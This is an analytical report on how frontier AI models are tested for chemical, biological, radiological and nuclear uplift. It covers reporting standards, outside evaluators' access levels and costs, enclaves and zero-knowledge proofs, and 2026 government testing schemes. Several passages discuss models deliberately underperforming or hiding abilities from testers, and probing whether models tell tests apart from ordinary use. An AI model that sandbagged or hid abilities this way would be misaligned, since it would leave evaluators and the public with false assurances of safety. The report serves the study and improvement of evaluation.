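1. Define the attacker. Participants had little or no training in the relevant science. The researchers set a maximum for each type of weapon and, except for nuclear weapons, a minimum.
2. Define the attack. Most participants planned for a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The plan had to cover every stage from getting materials to avoiding the authorities.
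3. Divide the participants into a group without the model, a group with it, and a group that gets it only on the second day, to revise a finished plan.
4. Grade the plans blind. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and others joined when the scores were far apart.
5. Test for material uplift, the significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale for both new and revised plans. One measure is enough, and the significance tests correct for the number of comparisons.
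6. Check three supporting criteria. At least 10 per cent of the plans had to involve expert-level instruction from the model, and over 70 per cent had to contain technical instructions, which a keyword search identified. The experts' estimates of the plan's success also had to exceed a line based on real attacks.

A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets all of these criteria. Results for all four types of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) met the first two supporting criteria. The keyword search flagged at least 96 per cent of plans for each type, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Screening signals like these justify further investigation but don't confirm a finding. Only the results for radiological weapons met all the criteria, including the one for material uplift.

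"Confirmed" has a narrow meaning here because nobody carried out the plans. Failing to confirm uplift also doesn't rule it out. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

The required gain of a tenth of the scale is also a problem for rare outcomes, because a model could double a small chance of disaster without reaching it. The lowest of the experts' average estimates gave biological plans made with the model a 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the gain would have been seven points, short of the required ten. Other measures, such as a plan's accuracy, could still have triggered the rule.

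The developer then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its filters. When the test was repeated, the results no longer exceeded the thresholds. This supports releasing the model with those protections, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. Specialists from the consultancy Nemesys Insights helped write the paper, which names no independent group that repeated the analysis.

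### What a reader needs to see

STREAM lists 28 items that a report on a chemistry or biology benchmark should contain. They include the attacker the developer has in mind, an example question, how the answers were marked, the exact model version and which safeguards were on. Readers also need the number of runs, the margin of error and details of the people who set the human baseline. Graders give each item one point, half a point or none.

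To judge a decision, readers most need to know what would have changed it. A test report should state which scores would rule an ability in or out, whether the developer chose them before the test, and any notable disagreement about the results. The ChatGPT agent card gives useful information about its questions and baselines, but its biology section doesn't state what set of scores would have kept the model below "High".

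A developer can leave out dangerous details and still get full marks under STREAM if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees the details and confirms in the report that it has seen them. A STREAM score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing a bad test. Gupta and colleagues say that no model report had fully met STREAM's criteria.

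GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biology results are hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, OpenAI's card gives an average human baseline of 40 per cent on its 350 virology questions from SecureBio, while experts averaged 22.1 per cent on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. A reader who confused the two tests would badly misjudge how a model compares with people.

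GovAI recommends that developers report uplift in a standard format and tie each threshold to a specific response. It also recommends testing the versions they give to trusted users, which may have fewer safeguards than the public product. A common set of tests could also help. SecureBio (2026) is developing biology evaluations for the European Commission in a consortium that includes GovAI and Nemesys Insights, so some of the people recommending common standards may also be paid to develop them.

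Better reports won't help much if the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. The study scored written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

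### Whether precaution makes the tests idle

If a developer adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, and can never rule one out for a leading model, it will add safeguards regardless of the test results. ChatGPT agent fits this description fairly well. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model, but thought its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

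The objection is weaker for models behind the frontier. Tests can still rank models, which lets a developer release a clearly weaker one without the most restrictive safeguards. Tests also affect when developers act. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra more than three weeks before it had a positive finding, and without early results it would have had no particular reason to pause then. Tests can also reveal unexpected risks. Most published trials had concentrated on biology, but Gupta and colleagues found the clearest uplift in radiological weapons, and the developer changed the model as a result.

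Some tests probably cannot affect the decision they are meant to inform. A developer can identify them by writing down, before testing, what it would do at each range of scores. If it would do the same thing at every score the model could plausibly get, the testers' few days would be better spent on something else.

### When "the model cannot" is justified

It can be reasonable to claim that a weak model is safe. A developer can support that claim with any of the three methods the Frontier Model Forum describes: comparing the model with an older one already judged safe, showing that it doesn't supply a skill attackers need, or simulating an attack.

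Comparing models on benchmarks can fail if the new model has gained an ability that the benchmarks don't measure, such as using a computer. Arguing that a model lacks a necessary skill works only if every realistic route to the weapon requires that skill, and experts disagree about whether this is true of hands-on laboratory skill. A simulated attack avoids that assumption but needs a trial large enough to detect a small effect. All three approaches also require thorough elicitation and a check that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

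A tester could further support the claim by measuring how often the whole procedure misses an ability. As in the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the tester would examine a mix of prepared models without knowing which were which. Some could do a harmless but equally difficult task, and some of those would hide that they could. If the tester caught all of 59 capable models, they could be 95 per cent confident that the procedure misses fewer than about one in 20 models of that kind. If the chance of a dangerous ability was 30 per cent before testing and the procedure had a 5 per cent miss rate, finding no such ability would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent.

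Even then, the conclusion would cover only that version of the model, with the tools, budget and kinds of user in the test, and only if the prepared models resembled the real one. It would also need a date, because better software or hosted fine-tuning could later give the same model abilities it lacked when testing ended. For a leading model that already beats specialists on most of the written tests, no published evidence comes close to this standard. Its developer can better justify saying that it found no sign of the ability under stated conditions, and choosing safeguards on the assumption that the tests may have missed it.

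## How much access evaluators get, and what more would cost

The developer's terms limit how thorough an outside tester can be. The developer decides which version of the model to supply, how many days the tester can use it, which documents to share, and what the tester may publish.

### What outsiders have received

The American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published the results in December 2024. More than a year later, Brundage and colleagues still cited the two institutes' pre-release tests, along with pilots by METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access. To their knowledge, the deepest access anyone had received consisted of testing through an API, some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions of the model, one staff interview, and private assurances from companies about specific claims.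 Most testers got less access than this.

Test periods have stayed short. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and four business days with GPT-6 Astra later that year. Brundage and colleagues report that early access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

Testers lose some of those days to problems with access. Brundage and colleagues describe very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers that switch to a weaker or compressed version of the model when their servers are busy, without telling the tester. A tester with four days can't easily repeat a spoiled run, and may never find out that the model changed.

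Testers also rarely, if ever, see training data or even basic documents about how the developer trained the model. For one METR evaluation, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. That is better than no confirmation, but outsiders can't check it. Companies also often refuse to rule out training on the tester's questions, so the tester may have to write a new set for the next model.

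Whether outside evaluators can publish their findings depends on their contracts, which are almost always confidential. METR and Irregular have published accounts of their own tests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have given details of some outside evaluations. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing but doesn't usually name the testers, and Brundage and colleagues say it is typically unclear whether those testers may discuss their work. If there is no outside report on a model, readers can't tell whether it had no outside testing or the testers couldn't publish.

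### Three levels of access, and what Europe asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. It is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also describes three standards that a developer's methods could meet, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

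| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, helpful-only and earlier versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds internal states, training signals and full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the safeguards work | Adds detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
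| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The match between levels and standards is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation of the Code, and they accept that others are possible. They also warn that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply.

Many testers do not get even Level 1 access. SecureBio had no helpful-only version of GPT-5.5 and far fewer than 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20. Giving every tester full Level 1 access would probably improve outside testing more than giving a few of them parts of Level 3.

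Developers have already granted parts of Level 2 separately. OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune some of its models on their own data and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and notes on their known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide all of Level 2 today.

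As of January 2026, nobody outside the developers had tried Level 3's white-box methods on a closed model. That still appears to be true. Apollo Research and AVERI were still asking for this access in May, and Anthropic had examined Mythos Preview's internal states in-house.

The level numbers can mislead in the same way as the older labels. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but put access to the model's raw reasoning in Level 2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in Level 1. If a report lists only "Level 1 access", readers can't tell whether the tester could see the reasoning.

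One kind of access can sometimes make up for another. When time is short, token probabilities help because evaluators need fewer repeated runs. Extra documents help much less because evaluators don't have time to read them.

### What deeper access could cost

The worst outcome is a stolen model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Of the examples Hurel and colleagues give, this is the closest to a leak through testers. But Meta had let the weights leave its machines, and the main proposals for deeper access avoid doing that.

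Other leaks could help an attacker who doesn't have the weights. The attacker could steal hazardous test results, or steal a tester's login to a helpful-only model and use the model until the login stops working.

The most certain burden on the company is staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions, remove secrets from documents and watch for misuse, often just before a launch. A 20-day test may also delay the release, and the model may change so much in that time that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

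Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each of their seven risks. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means no rating.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding the model | Tampering | Safety bypass | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Access left open |
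|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompt | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
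| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative. A developer can use the matrix to choose protections but not to decide whether a test is worth its risk.

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals, in which they include fine-tuning, the riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in Level 2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The disagreement shrinks if the tester fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's machines and the developer deletes it afterwards, because tampering with that copy can't affect customers. The copy may still answer dangerous requests, but so do the helpful-only models that several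 testers have used.

Test data and results have a "high" rating for accidental leaks, the same as the model's internals. Every tester produces results, including one with only a chat window, so some of the risk that developers associate with deeper access remains even if they refuse it.

Hurel and colleagues rate stolen logins as a "medium" risk for most types of access and a "high" risk for computing infrastructure. They still single them out, along with accounts that stay open after a test, because both make every other risk worse. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and had used them to copy large amounts of customer data without needing to break into Salesforce itself. A small evaluation group with access to several developers' models could be a similar target.

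The protections against this are ordinary and fairly cheap. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically and a check of the evaluator's security before the test starts. Developers should probably require these before debating whether to give evaluators access to token probabilities.

### Ways to look inside without taking the model away

The simplest compromise is for the developer to run the measurement on its own machines and return the result, so the weights stay where they are. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's internal states distinguish test questions from ordinary ones. The tester sends 2,000 prompts, including both kinds. The developer runs the model on them, records its internal states, trains a probe on half the prompts, and reports, as a percentage, how well the probe tells the two kinds apart on the other half.

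This works well for questions the tester thought of in advance, but less well for following up on a surprising result, since each new measurement needs another request. The tester also has to trust that the developer used the right model and ran the probe correctly. If the developer returns the internal states instead of a summary, the tester can investigate more freely, but enough of them may reveal how the model is built.

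A secure enclave reduces how much the developer and tester need to trust each other. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read, and it can give both sides evidence of which program is running. The developer could load the model and the tester a private set of questions, and only the agreed scores would come out. Neither side would see what the other had loaded, so the weights would stay private and the developer couldn't train on the questions.

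Enclaves aren't yet practical for routine tests of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to run, and that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. Attackers can also sometimes infer secrets from a machine's timing or power use. In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) reports that the American institute began working in March with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. This early work could make enclaves more usable.

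On-site work needs the least new technology. The tester goes to the developer's office, passes a background check, and uses the company's computers or reads documents in a supervised room. Other industries do this routinely. The tester can follow up on a strange result the same day, which is hard to do through fixed requests. But each visit takes staff time from both the developer and the tester, and a small group can't keep people in several companies' offices at once. Whoever controls the computers may also be able to see the tester's private questions.

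The most technically ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model on an agreed test and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint got a particular score. Anyone can check the proof, and the check would fail if the developer had changed the answers or substituted another model.

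Such a proof would let a tester using an API confirm which model is answering. It would also have to cover the public version, since a proof for one fingerprint doesn't apply to a model with a different one. Proofs for very large models currently take too much computing to be routine.

Even if a zero-knowledge proof were perfect and took little computation, it would confirm only the score. Suppose it establishes that a model got 31 per cent on 300 virology questions. The same model might get 60 per cent with a better prompt or after fine-tuning, or it might have answered some questions wrong on purpose. The proof would be valid in each case. Zero-knowledge proofs can therefore stop a developer from misreporting a result, but they can't show that a model lacks an ability.

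### The 2026 arrangements

The agreements held by CAISI, the American institute, are the furthest along. In May 2026 it announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By that month it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, where testers can use information that a nonprofit can't hold. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

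CAISI's announcement doesn't mention a minimum number of days, access to internal states, or which results the public will see. The institute has no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could close it or change its work. Microsoft has a similar agreement with Britain's AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

A second American scheme covers only hacking. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order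 rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval.

Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest test the order describes is about as long as the shortest one the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer three and still take part. The order doesn't specify whether "access" means an API, a version without safeguards or something deeper. It also doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

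The administration finished the details of its voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Officials didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how they would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026), and they had not given a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). No developer appears to have said publicly that a model has gone through the process.

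Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test would show attackers which abilities the government worries about and let developers train for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that nobody has published the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would keep the tests classified, so it answers the secrecy argument fairly well, although the centres depend on some of the agencies whose work they would be checking.

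The newest promise came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Neither company appears to have announced that these evaluators have started work.

Embedding evaluators at the company could solve the problem of short test periods, because they would work there all year and wouldn't have to fit all their testing into the week before a launch. It could also provide much of what on-site testing offers. How much it adds depends on whether the evaluators can run their own experiments on the model's internals and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

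Embedding evaluators with a developer also creates a risk of conflicts of interest, a long-standing problem in accounting. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so it had a strong reason to keep Enron happy and was partly judging work it had helped design. An evaluator who works alongside the developer's engineers every day and helps them fix problems could end up in the same position. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited. Both rules seem especially important for embedded staff.

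### A pilot that compares access with its cost

Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to start piloting deeper audits. A useful pilot would measure whether deeper access changes testers' conclusions, and separate that from the effect of having more time.

Five developers could each supply two closed models that newer ones have replaced. A leak would then do less damage, and no launch would depend on the result. Two teams of similar skill would test each model in biology, chemistry and hacking. Both would spend 20 business days at Level 1 and then submit a sealed conclusion on whether the model crosses a threshold fixed in advance.

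Both teams would then get another 20 business days. One team, chosen at random, would stay at Level 1. The other would get access to fine-tuning and token probabilities for the first ten days and internal states for the last ten, and would submit a new conclusion after each stage. The organisers would count how often each team changed its conclusion. They would also include a few copies of the model prepared with a known hidden ability, to check whether the changed conclusions were more accurate.

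Testing ten models in three subjects would give 30 conclusions for each kind of access. If extra time alone changed 5 per cent of them and deeper access changed 30 per cent, the pilot would have at best about a three in four chance of detecting the difference. If deeper access changed none of the 30, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that it changes fewer than about one in ten conclusions. Conclusions about the same model aren't fully independent, so both figures are somewhat optimistic.

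The downsides of more access are harder to measure. The developers could log the hours their staff spent, but ten tests without a theft would still be compatible with a theft in about one test in four. The organisers could learn more about the risk of theft by replacing the model with a worthless stand-in, hiring attackers to target the evaluators' accounts and the test machines, and recording which protections failed.

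If the team with only extra time changed its conclusions as often as the other team, developers should offer more days first. If most of the useful changes came with fine-tuning, hosted fine-tuning on a disposable copy would provide the benefit without exposing the model's internals. Spending heavily on enclaves and on-site white-box work would be justified if evaluators examining internal states found dangerous abilities that both earlier stages had missed, and if the hired attackers couldn't reach the model.
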